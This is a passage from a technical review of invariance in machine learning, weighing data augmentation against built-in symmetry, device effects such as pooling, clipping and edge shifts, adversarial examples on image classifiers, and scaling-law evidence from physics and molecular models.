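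The result was the opposite for molecules, where augmented training reduced the error on the original, aligned test molecules for most properties. On QM7b, a smaller collection, the error in predicting the dipole moment (a vector that describes how charge is distributed) fell from 100 to 52 thousandths of an atomic unit with augmentation and to 41 with an equivariant network. On QM9, the error in the dipole's magnitude fell from 275 to 245 thousandths of a debye with augmentation and to 131 with an equivariant network.

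A dataset can therefore be strongly aligned without the alignment being useful for the task. Lawrence and colleagues tested this by predicting the label from an object's orientation alone, with and without random rotation. On ModelNet40, orientation alone gave 12.5% accuracy, against 8.9% after rotation, a ratio of 1.41. For the QM9 properties, the ratios of errors were between 1.02 and 1.05. When they turned the QM7b molecules so that every dipole pointed along the same axis, the ratio rose to about 3.5, and an ordinary network beat an equivariant one. They have not yet found a threshold above which invariance stops being worthwhile.

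This explains why invariance did little harm on the molecules, but not why it helped. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small groups of atoms occur at many angles even when the whole molecule is aligned, so a network benefits from recognizing them at any angle. When they cut each QM9 molecule into neighborhoods, the alignment score fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. But small patches of ModelNet40 objects also scored low (55.6% for patches of ten points), and invariance did not help there, so local variety can't be enough to produce the benefit, though it may be necessary.

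### Harm without any change of label

Invariance can also increase regression error even when the true function is exactly invariant. Lawrence and colleagues show that this can happen when features outnumber samples, as they effectively do in many neural networks.

Lawrence and colleagues explain that a non-invariant feature can be a useful substitute for an invariant one. Suppose the label depends on an object's size, and larger objects in the data also tend to point north. Direction has no effect on the label, but it provides a second, noisy measurement of size. Augmentation makes direction useless, so the regression must rely on size alone. They prove that if a few such correlations (fewer than the number of samples) are very strong, augmentation increases the variance of the predictions without reducing their bias.

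Augmentation can increase error even if every orientation is equally likely. Consider an example with 100 samples and 400 independent features of equal variance, 110 of them invariant, where the noise variance and the squared size of the true weights are both 1. Without a ridge penalty, the large-sample formulas give an excess risk of about 1.1 for ordinary regression and 10.1 for augmentation. Augmentation leaves 110 usable features, just enough to fit the noise in 100 samples exactly, but only with large, erratic weights. With all 400 features, ordinary regression can spread the noise over many small weights. A ridge penalty usually controls this error, so a designer who tunes the penalty should worry less about it than about a correlation between orientation and label.

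### Randomizing only the features that mislead

Augmentation can randomize one part of an input and leave another alone, a choice that exact invariance to a group does not give the designer. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied how to use this choice when the data come from many domains, such as cameras, hospitals or microphones, and the classifier has to work in domains absent from training. Some features that vary between domains are misleading, but others help in every domain.

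Gao and colleagues' main example is wildlife cameras. The exact arrangement of trees behind an animal identifies the camera but doesn't help the classifier at a new one. The kind of habitat differs from camera to camera too, but it helps identify the species, since wild African elephants, for example, don't live in Guatemala. If the animal is blurred, habitat may be the best clue. A targeted augmentation therefore cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has also photographed that species. For bird recordings, they pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the colors of the spectrogram to imitate changes in microphone gain.

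The table gives macro-F1 in percent on cameras and microphones absent from the training data.

| Training | Wildlife cameras | Bird recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Backgrounds from anywhere | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Backgrounds that fit the species or region | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Randomizing everything worked better than randomizing nothing, and randomizing everything except the habitat worked best. On tissue slides from new hospitals, varying only the stain colors raised accuracy to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best other method Gao and colleagues tried.

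They also analyze a linear model with unlimited data from each of D training domains. Let C be the excess error of a model that ignores every feature that varies between domains. In their simulation, five of these features are helpful and 500 are misleading. For D = 200, their bounds imply that the excess error is exactly C if augmentation randomizes all 505 features, at least 0.60C without augmentation, and at most 0.07C if augmentation randomizes only the 500 misleading ones. Without augmentation, the model memorizes chance pairings of misleading and helpful features in the 200 domains. The result assumes that the designer can tell which features are helpful and which are misleading, which is easier when they are recognizable objects, such as trees and elephants, than it is in most data.

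The same sound can be noise in one task and informative in another. Insect noise interfered with Lostanlen and colleagues' detector of migrating birds, and PCEN improved the detector partly by flattening that noise. In Gao and colleagues' data, insect calls help identify the region, so a front end that suppresses steady background noise could remove a useful clue.

The invariances a network learns can affect how useful its features are for new tasks. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) trained networks on synthetic pictures of objects with controlled transformations, froze them, and trained only a new output layer for other objects. Whether the network had learned the invariances the new task required often mattered at least as much as the number of training pictures or the architecture. Learning the wrong invariances made the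 features less useful.

### Adversarial examples

Other research connects invariance with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a classifier fail. In the familiar kind, a change too small for people to notice alters the classifier's answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the reverse in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, where the classifier gives the same answer despite a change that people think should alter it.

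Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. It outputs the class scores and a large remainder that isn't used for classification. They combined the class scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on a standard network. They attribute these results to the usual training loss, which a network can minimize without using any more evidence than it needs to predict the label. They propose adding a loss term that penalizes the network if the remainder still predicts the label.

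These networks learned excessive invariance unintentionally, but designers can also cause it deliberately. A common defense against small alterations trains a classifier to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of a training image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that this defense made classifiers more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes in an image's real content.

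Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that distance in pixels is a poor measure of meaning. Some images of a 3 are closer to an image of a 5 than to other images of a 3, so no single distance limit includes all harmless changes and excludes all harmful ones. They tested a digit classifier that was mathematically certified to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they turned digits into other digits. The classifier agreed with human labelers on 60% of the examples made by an algorithm and 12% of those made by hand. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep its answer even when the digit had changed. Alterations by hand changed the human label in 88% of attempts with a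 limit of 0.4, but in only 26% with a limit of 0.3.

For the choice between features and augmentation, this is evidence against a badly chosen invariance. Some pixel changes below a given size alter the label, whereas rotating a ball or applying a fixed microphone gain does not. Some evidence also suggests that the trade-off is less severe than it first appeared. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that training on both kinds of adversarial example at once made models fairly robust to both. It also found that an earlier algorithm for generating the examples assigned wrong labels. Tramèr and colleagues had people label their examples, so this objection doesn't affect the agreement figures above.

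Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, make the stronger claim that invariance can reduce robustness even when the transformation preserves the label, as shifting an image does. They prove that a linear classifier that gives all circular shifts of an image the same label can use only the image's average brightness. Suppose one class is a single white dot (1) on a gray background (0), and the other is a single black dot (−1) on the same background. An ordinary linear classifier can use the dot's own pixel, so an attacker has to change the image by a distance of 1 to reach the decision boundary. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the average, which reduces that distance to 1/√d for an image of d pixels, or about 0.036 for a 28 × 28 image. They also prove that a simple, infinitely wide convolutional network behaves the same way,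 and real networks did so in their experiments.

The weakness comes from combining invariance with linearity. The sum of the cubed pixel values, which is the triple correlation at zero lags, is also shift-invariant. It equals 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. The smallest change that makes it zero is to halve the dot and add an opposite half-strength dot elsewhere, a distance of √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 whatever the image size. No shift-invariant classifier can exceed this distance for both classes, since a white dot and a black dot in different places are only 1.41 apart. Invariance itself therefore reduces the distance from 1 to 0.71, and averaging causes the rest of the reduction. Averaging also makes the classifier more sensitive to random noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every pixel of a 28 × 28 image, the classifier that uses average brightness would be wrong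 about 36% of the time and the one that uses cubes almost never.

Singla and colleagues also experimented on real images. Their most controlled experiment used a single convolutional layer on handwritten digits and varied only the padding around the image, which determines how shift-invariant the network is. The more invariant versions were less robust to attack. On larger photographs, the older network AlexNet was less shift-invariant and more robust than its successors, but these networks differ in many other ways. In one synthetic test, where the classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, the shift-invariant network was more robust. Attackers had to change the input by 0.27 on average to fool it, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary network. Shifting a wave only produces another mixture of the same sine and cosine, so invariance added no new directions in which the classes could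 become close.

Other results also favor built-in symmetry. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that networks equivariant to rotation and scale were clearly more accurate under attack than ordinary convolutional networks, without training on adversarial examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites a finding that rotation-equivariant networks are much less vulnerable to attacks that use geometric changes. The transfer guarantee predicts this for attacks inside the group. For attacks outside it, the effect of invariance seems to depend on the data and on how the network computes the invariant quantity.

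### Keeping what the task needs

The simplest remedy is a smaller group. Suppose a strap holds a sensor to the thigh and can slide around the leg but not flip over. If the sensor's z axis runs along the leg, sliding rotates the readings about z only, and the two features

z and √(x² + y²)

do not change. When the wearer stands, gravity lies along the leg and the features are (1, 0) in units of gravity. When the wearer sits, the thigh is horizontal and they are (0, 1). The length of the reading is 1 in both cases. Invariance to the smaller group keeps the exact guarantee for a sliding strap and the difference between sitting and standing. It gives no protection if someone puts the strap on upside down, which reverses z.

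If the sensor really can point anywhere, the designer needs a reference other than the sensor's own axes. The body would be a better reference for posture than the Earth. The 2018 results show that the Earth is the wrong choice, because posture is the body's orientation relative to it. Yurtman and colleagues describe an earlier system in which the wearer holds two known postures for a few seconds after putting the sensor on. Let c be the gravity reading while the wearer stands for calibration, and a the gravity reading later, both scaled to length 1. Mounting the sensor differently rotates both readings and leaves their inner product a · c unchanged. For a sensor on the trunk, this product is 1 when the wearer stands and 0 when the wearer lies flat. The second posture fixes the remaining axes, so the system can also distinguish lying on the back from lying on the side. The invariance no longer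 discards the posture, because the classifier has a second measurement that rotates with the first. However, wearers have to calibrate the sensor every time they put it on, and again if it slips.

Where calibration is impractical, the designer can give the classifier both the invariant features and the original axes. Yurtman and colleagues cite a study in which adding the magnitude of the acceleration to its three components slightly improved accuracy over the components alone. However, the classifier is no longer guaranteed to be invariant to sensor orientation, because it can rely on the original axes, and training on correctly mounted sensors will make this more likely. Randomly rotating the original axes in some of the training windows would reduce this reliance. The right proportion of windows to rotate is the share of sensors that people will mount wrongly, which the designer has to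 estimate from real use.

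## Does the invariance hold exactly in a real system?

The third premise of the transfer guarantee is that the invariance is exact. In the proofs, a delay, gain or rotation is an operation on stored numbers. In practice, the change usually happens to a sound, movement or scene before a device converts it into numbers, and every device has a limited window, range and resolution.

### New readings at the edge of the window

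The Fourier proof for delays assumes a circular shift, so a delay of one reading turns the window (1, 2, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 2, 0). A real delay instead brings in the reading from just before the window. If that reading was 3, the window becomes (3, 1, 2, 0), and its autocorrelation at lag 0 rises from 5 to 14.

*Don't Think It Twice* (2024) points out that two windows of L readings that start S readings apart share L − S of them. A real delay is therefore a circular delay plus a residual at the edge, which here is (3, 0, 0, 0). The magnitudes of two complex numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves do, so if we scale the Fourier transform to preserve a signal's norm, the Fourier magnitudes change by at most the norm of the residual. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) proves a similar bound for two-dimensional maps whose vacated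 edge is filled with zeros.

If a delay replaces d of the window's 128 readings with unrelated ones of the same strength, the residual's norm is typically √(2d/128) times the signal's norm, or 0.13 times for one reading and 0.40 times for ten. The residual is much smaller during a steady walk if the window holds a whole number of strides, because the readings that enter nearly repeat those that leave. It is largest for a single event near the edge, such as a stumble, which can leave the window altogether.

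Augmentation can avoid this problem if the designer has long recordings and cuts training windows from them at different starting times. Circularly shifted training copies contain an artificial jump where the end of the signal meets its beginning. *Learning by Shifting* (2026) trained a network to give similar features to two views of a time series, and compared circularly shifted views with views whose overlap was controlled. A nearest-neighbor classifier using the features scored 62.62% with circular shifts and 67.17% with the controlled views. For a linear classifier, the gap was about one point. The paper attributes the difference partly to the jumps.

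### Keeping every second sample

Convolution passes a shift on to its output, but most convolutional networks also shrink their maps along the way, for example by keeping only every second value. This can break shift invariance even in a network that averages over all positions at the end. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the problem with a short sequence. The table shows the effect on this sequence of a common pooling step, which takes the larger of each pair of neighbors. The sequence wraps around at the ends, so there are no edge effects.

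| Step | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Larger of each pair | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Every second value | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Every second value, after blurring | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

Before the network drops any values, the two columns are shifted copies of each other. Afterward, their averages are 0.5 and 1. This false difference is due to aliasing, which occurs when values vary too fast for the coarser grid to capture. Only shifts by a multiple of the total reduction factor avoid it. Azulay and Weiss (2018) note in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that this factor is 60 in one well-known network, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts.

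Azulay and Weiss then measured how often a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label of 1,000 photographs. When they moved the frame within an ordinary photograph, the label changed in about 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network. When they shrank the photograph and moved it on a black background, the label changed in almost 30% of cases. All the networks had been trained with randomly positioned crops, but this augmentation had not made them invariant in general. They were almost invariant for photographs that resembled the training images and much less so for unusual ones. Azulay and Weiss contrast these networks with a classifier that uses only the power spectrum, which is invariant to translation for every pattern.

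Zhang's remedy is to blur each map slightly before discarding values. With the blur, both averages in the table's last row are 0.75. On small photographs, an ordinary network gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 88.1% of the time. Training on shifted copies raised this to 96.6%, the strongest blur alone raised it to 98.1%, and the two together raised it to 98.8%. Blurring also made a 50-layer network slightly more accurate on large photographs. The same problem occurs with sound. In *Improving Sound Event Classification by Increasing Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), modified pooling raised consistency under the smallest time shift from 82.0% to 92.5%.

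Blurring only partly solves the problem because the next nonlinearity can bring the difference back. If the next layer subtracts 0.75 and replaces negative values with zero, the last row becomes (0, 0.25, 0, 0.25) and (0, 0, 0, 0). Azulay and Weiss found that networks with blurring still changed their label in about 15% of cases when tested on shrunken photographs.

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found an exact remedy. A network can keep every second value in two ways, and a shift only swaps them. Their network keeps whichever result has the larger norm. For both columns of the table, the candidates are (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), up to a shift, so the network selects (1, 1, 1, 1). On small photographs, this gave 100% consistency under circular shifts, even before training, and raised accuracy.

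The exact remedy also preserved consistency on unfamiliar data. When Chaman and Dokmanić flipped the test photographs upside down, their network stayed 100% consistent, although every network's accuracy dropped below 50%. Consistency fell from 97.84% to 84.94% for a network trained on shifted copies and from 98.19% to 89.21% for one that used blurring. But when shifts pushed pixels out of the frame and zeros filled the gap, the exact network's consistency was only 95.12%, about the same as the 95.13% of the network with blurring.

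### Current vision models

Many current vision models are transformers that cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and process each patch as a unit. Moving the image by a few pixels changes what each patch contains. Camera movement can also shift the image by a fraction of a pixel, and choosing different existing pixels cannot undo that shift.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) presents a transformer built for such shifts. The model filters out fast variation before each reduction in resolution and around each nonlinearity. Its attention layers multiply channels together and sum the products over positions, which cancels the effect of a shift, as in the power spectrum. The table compares this model with the original transformer and a version that uses Chaman and Dokmanić's method, all under circular shifts. Worst-case accuracy counts a photograph as correct only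 if the network classifies it correctly under all 169 shifts of up to three pixels, in half-pixel steps.

| Network | Accuracy | Same label after whole-pixel shift | Same label after half-pixel shift | Worst-case accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Chaman and Dokmanić's method | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

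Near-exact invariance raised worst-case accuracy by about ten points but didn't raise average accuracy, and training took seven times as long. The alias-free network was also the most robust when Michaeli and Soudry cut shifted crops from larger photographs, although its design doesn't guarantee invariance to such shifts.

Real shifts can still change the output of a network designed to be invariant to circular ones. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop by one pixel, so that one column of the scene left the frame and another entered. At least one such shift changed the predicted class of 6.6% of photographs for DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabeled images, and 2.7% for a convolutional network built to be invariant to circular shifts. The features were less stable than the predicted classes. When Shifman and Weiss used the features to find the most similar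 of 1,300 photographs in the same class, a one-pixel shift could change the result for 38% of photographs with DINOv2 and 10% with the convolutional network. This is a strict test, since many photographs in a class may be almost equally similar.

Their remedy scores every possible smaller crop with a fixed filter and classifies only the highest-scoring one. The chosen crop usually moves with the scene, so the method is a form of canonicalization for shifts. It reduced the 6.6% to 1.2% but also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%.

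Newer models still depend on position. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes noise patterns in the features of several recent models, and some of these patterns appear at fixed places such as the image border. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) averaged the outputs of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, over four positions of the patch grid. This raised the overlap score on a standard pixel-labeling task from 48.82 to 49.58 but took about four times as long. On street scenes, ordinary averaging over shifted copies achieved about half the gain, so some of the improvement comes from averaging itself.

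Models that answer questions about images are also sensitive to shifts. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images circularly by up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found a similar 16.8% for a small version of the newer Qwen3-VL. The shifts made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, so average accuracy barely changed.

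### Loud and quiet recordings

Changing the gain no longer multiplies the signal by a constant at both ends of a device's range. Suppose a recorder can store only values between −1 and 1. If the gain doubles, 0.5 and 0.75 should become 1 and 1.5, but the recorder stores 1 and 1. Dividing by the norm gives (0.55, 0.83) before the change and (0.71, 0.71) after it. No feature can undo this clipping, because many different signals produce the same clipped recording.

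The recorder rounds each value to the nearest step, which matters most for quiet signals. A 16-bit recording has 32,768 steps on each side of zero, but a signal at a thousandth of the maximum amplitude reaches only about 33 of them. Rounding can change a value in that signal by up to about 1.5% of the signal's peak.

Electronic noise usually matters sooner. The device records a · s + n, where a is the gain, s is the signal, and n is noise added after the gain. If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise at normal gain, the two are equally strong at a tenth of that gain. Normalization restores the overall level but not the signal-to-noise ratio. A test that rescales stored recordings misses this effect because it scales the noise along with the signal.

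PCEN also has a lower limit. Ignoring its other parameters, it divides each band's energy E by M + ε, where M is the running average and ε is 10⁻⁶. For a steady sound, E equals M, so without ε the ratio would be 1 at every level.

| E = M | E / (M + ε) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |

The invariance is almost exact down to an energy of 10⁻⁴ but fails by 10⁻⁶. A smaller ε would extend the range but would also amplify faint noise in nearly silent bands. Whether 10⁻⁶ is small depends on the units, so the same ε can work for one audio format and fail for another.

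### Pixel grids and uneven sensors

Software can rotate three-axis readings or a point cloud almost exactly, because it only has to multiply coordinates by a matrix. Photographs are harder to rotate exactly. A quarter turn moves every pixel of a square image onto another pixel, but most other angles put pixels between grid points, so the software has to interpolate. For example, suppose an image's only nonzero pixel has a value of 1 and is one step to the right of the center. After a 45-degree turn with standard bilinear interpolation, the pixel diagonal to the center has a value of 0.59 and two of its neighbors have 0.21 each. The values still sum to 1, but their Euclidean norm has fallen from 1 to 0.65.

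Interpolation affects fine detail most and smooth areas hardly at all. It also creates a mismatch between augmented and real images, because rotated training copies are slightly blurred, while photos taken with a rotated camera are sharp.

Rotating motion sensor readings doesn't require interpolation, but a sensor's axes may differ in sensitivity. If the x axis reads 5% too high, gravity has a length of 1.05 when it lies along x and 1.00 when it lies along y. The sensor reports D · R · s, where s is the true signal, R is the rotation, and the diagonal matrix D holds the sensitivities. The length is invariant to every rotation only if the sensitivities are all equal. Dividing each axis's reading by its sensitivity before computing the length corrects this. A test that rotates stored readings computes R · D · s instead, which has the same length for every rotation. TRI-HAR's identical scores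 on original and artificially rotated recordings therefore don't show that it would score the same with sensors that had physically turned.

### Standard orientations that jump

Canonicalization can be exactly invariant and still turn a small change in its input into a large change in its output. Suppose a window's readings have a variance of 1.01 along x and 1.00 along y. Principal-axis alignment puts x first. If noise changes the variances to 1.00 and 1.01, the alignment puts y first, and the aligned signal turns by 90 degrees although the readings have hardly changed.

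A better rule can't remove every such jump. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that for rotations of n points in d dimensions, no continuous canonicalization exists if n ≥ d ≥ 2. This covers any window of three or more three-axis readings. For example, a rule could rotate two points in the plane until the first lies on the positive x axis. It leaves the points (0.001, 0) and (0, 1) where they are. If the first point moves to (−0.001, 0), the rule rotates both points by half a turn, which sends the second to (0, −1).

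*A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) attributes the poor performance of some canonicalization methods to these jumps. Dym and colleagues solve the problem with a form of frame averaging whose weights change smoothly and reach zero before an orientation becomes ambiguous. In three dimensions, their construction needs up to n(n − 1) orientations, or 16,256 for a window of 128 readings.

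The theorem applies only to methods that output a rotated copy of the input. Lengths, inner products and Kobayashi and colleagues' feature do not require a choice of axes, so they change gradually when the readings do. This gives them a practical advantage over alignment for noisy data, although alignment keeps more of the signal.

### How much exactness is enough

One can reply that approximate invariance is good enough. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a circular shift reduced DINOv2's score for labeling pixels only from 0.762 to 0.760, whereas a quarter turn reduced it to 0.456. A worst-case form of Maruyama's bound supports the reply. Suppose that transforming an input moves its features by at most δ, and that the loss is L-Lipschitz in the features, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance they move. Then

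|ℓ(ψ(g·x), y) − ℓ(ψ(x), y)| ≤ L · δ

where ψ(x) are the features. With δ = 0.02 and L = 5, for example, the loss changes by at most 0.1.

How much the error rate can rise depends on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Suppose the margin changes by at most K times the distance the features move. If the features move by at most δ, every correctly classified input with a margin above Kδ stays correct. The error rate can therefore rise by at most the share of inputs that are classified correctly with a margin of Kδ or less.

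Both bounds are useful only if the constants are small. Rosenfeld and colleagues give an example in which shifts of a few pixels changed the probability of an answer drastically, rather than moving it slightly around 50%. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. It can be enough for sorting a photo collection, but a monitoring system that labels successive video frames needs consistent answers.

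To measure δ before deployment, an engineer needs pairs of inputs that differ by the real transformation. For delay, the engineer can cut windows from one long recording at different starting times. For gain, the engineer can play the same sound at several recorder settings, including the loudest and quietest expected in use. For rotation, a machine can repeat one movement with the sensor mounted at different angles. The features should come from the complete system, including all its filtering and rounding.

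The largest distance between paired features estimates δ, but the distance may be larger for new inputs. If 99% of inputs stay within δ and the loss never exceeds B, the expected loss changes by at most Lδ + 0.01B. Repeating a recording without changing anything shows how much of the distance is noise.

The distance also needs a scale. Zhang compares it with the average distance between different images, and Wani and colleagues do much the same. The features of their shifted images had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to those of the originals. For two vectors of equal length, that is a distance of about 14% of their length, and about 6% of the shifts changed the answer. L is hard to estimate tightly for a deep network, so the engineer should also count how many labels change on the same pairs.

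## Do more data and compute make built-in invariance unnecessary?

AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, has rotational symmetry built into its network. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, uses augmentation instead. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a wider trend toward augmentation among models trained on large datasets, including several that generate molecules or materials. Their designers found that augmentation performed about as well as built-in symmetry, with simpler code and less computation. These models are all transformers, and their tasks involve only a few symmetries, including ones that transformers learn efficiently.

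Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that exploit more computation tend to overtake methods that rely on hand-built knowledge. On this view, a large enough model will discover a symmetry as it would any other regularity. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect otherwise. Training gradually narrows down a set of candidate functions. An ordinary network starts with almost all functions, while an equivariant network starts with only those that respect the symmetry, so all of its training goes toward choosing among them. This could help however much data there is.

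Most of the evidence comes from measuring accuracy on data like the training set. A model can be very accurate on such data and still fail when a sensor is rotated, so these results are only indirect evidence about robustness.

### How much data a symmetry saves

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) calculates the benefit of built-in invariance for simple models. If the correct output is invariant and all transformed versions of an input (its orbit) are equally likely, averaging a predictor's outputs over each orbit lowers its expected squared error by exactly the variance of those outputs within an orbit. Augmentation penalizes this same variance.

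For linear regression with n samples, d features and noise variance σ², the expected saving is

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1)

where dim A is the number of independent directions in the weights that the symmetry rules out. (This holds for independent, normally distributed features of equal variance and n > d + 1.) Consider windows of 128 readings. Invariance to flipping the sign of one reading rules out one direction, but invariance to circular delays rules out 127, because the only linear feature that delays leave unchanged is the average. With 1,000 samples and σ² = 1, the savings are 0.001 and 0.146.

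This formula supports both sides to some extent. With 100,000 samples, the second saving falls to 0.0013, which hardly matters. But the excess error of ordinary regression falls at the same rate, so the invariant predictor's excess error is still only 1/128 as large.

The theorem's assumption that all versions are equally likely also rules out the change in orientation between training and test data. If sensors point in every direction equally often in training, turning them randomly at test time doesn't change the data distribution. The theorem therefore describes how much data a symmetry saves, not how accurate a model is on new orientations. When some orientations are more common than others, averaging over them can even increase the error, as in the linear example with correlated features.

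*Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that augmentation only during training missed a performance target that an equivariant model reached. Augmentation matched the equivariant model once predictions were also averaged over the orbit at test time. However, the equivariant model was itself an ordinary network averaged over the orbit, so the two methods had become the same computation. The result does not extend to networks with equivariant layers, such as group convolutions.

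In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025), the error on QM9 molecules fell faster with more data when the symmetry was built in than when the same network was trained with augmentation. With little data, however, the augmented network was sometimes more accurate. This contradicts the common view that built-in symmetry helps most when data are scarce.

### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues tested the effect of scale on a problem with an exact symmetry. They simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The network receives the objects' shapes and positions at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. Rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct predictions in the same way.

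They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant transformer of similar design, using training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For each budget C, they tried several ways of dividing it between a larger network and longer training. The lowest achievable losses followed these curves:

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

At 10¹⁸ operations, the equivariant network's loss is about 8 millionths, compared with about 15 millionths for the other network. Its loss was roughly half as large throughout the tested range. The confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap, so the experiment does not clearly show the gap closing or widening. If extrapolated, the curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations, but a small error in either exponent would move that point enormously or remove it. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim beyond the range they tested, which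 ended at about a millionth of the compute budget of the largest language models of the time.

The best way to divide additional compute between model size and training data also differed. With ten times the compute, the ordinary transformer should be about twice as large and train on five times as much data, while the equivariant one should be almost five times as large and train on twice as much data. A comparison that fixes model size or training length could therefore favor one of them by accident.

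The equivariant network's slower running time may cancel much of its advantage. Brehmer and colleagues counted nominal operations, but two models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten. The equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently because it performs many small operations. According to the first curve, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss, so a tenfold difference in speed would almost offset the benefit of built-in symmetry. Better software could reduce the difference in speed.

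In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data. With little data, repeated many times, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. Augmentation closed this gap when training ran for thousands of passes through the data. When each example came up only once, the equivariant network remained ahead and augmentation made no difference, because the ordinary transformer saw each example in only one orientation with or without it.

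All these results are for scenes generated the same way as the training scenes. They show that a correct constraint can save computation even when data are plentiful, but they do not measure robustness to distribution shift.

### Forces between atoms

In a later study, the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. They fitted the loss to a curve proportional to C^(−γ), where C is compute, so a larger γ means the loss falls faster as compute increases. The last column of the table is calculated from γ.

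| Network | γ | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.142 | about 130 times as much |
| Equivariant, with vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| Invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| Equivariant, with higher-order features | 0.403 | 6 times |

Measuring training time on identical hardware gave the same ranking, which answers the objection about nominal operations. The third row is encouraging for designers of invariant features because distances and angles scaled better than equivariant vectors.

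However, symmetry may not explain all the differences. The network that uses distances and angles combines information from four atoms at a time, while the others combine only two. The higher-order network also scaled better when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised the maximum order of its features from 2 to 4. Both versions were equivariant, so that improvement must come from a richer description of the geometry, which may also explain part of the difference between the rows.

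Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to replace the built-in symmetry with augmentation and test-time averaging. The unconstrained network overfitted when they trained it on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Augmentation prevented this and restored γ to about 0.14, the value for fresh data, but the gap to the higher-order network kept growing. Adding the loss on five rotated copies of each molecule did not change γ and multiplied training compute by six. Averaging predictions over rotations at test time reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

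These results conflict with the roughly constant gap that Brehmer and colleagues found, but the tasks and architectures differed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not train ordinary transformers stably on this task, so they did not test the kind of network AlphaFold 3 uses. They also left out canonicalization and frame averaging. They measured the loss on held-out molecules from the same collection, so they did not test a distribution shift either.

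### Networks that learn a symmetry from the data

Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025), in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, tested how consistently an ordinary convolutional network treats rotated inputs. They trained it to remove noise from randomly rotated molecules, represented as three-dimensional grids. The network learned to treat rotated molecules consistently even when it was trained on 1% of the data or shrunk to a sixteenth of its full size. Its outputs for rotated and unrotated inputs differed by less than its usual reconstruction error.

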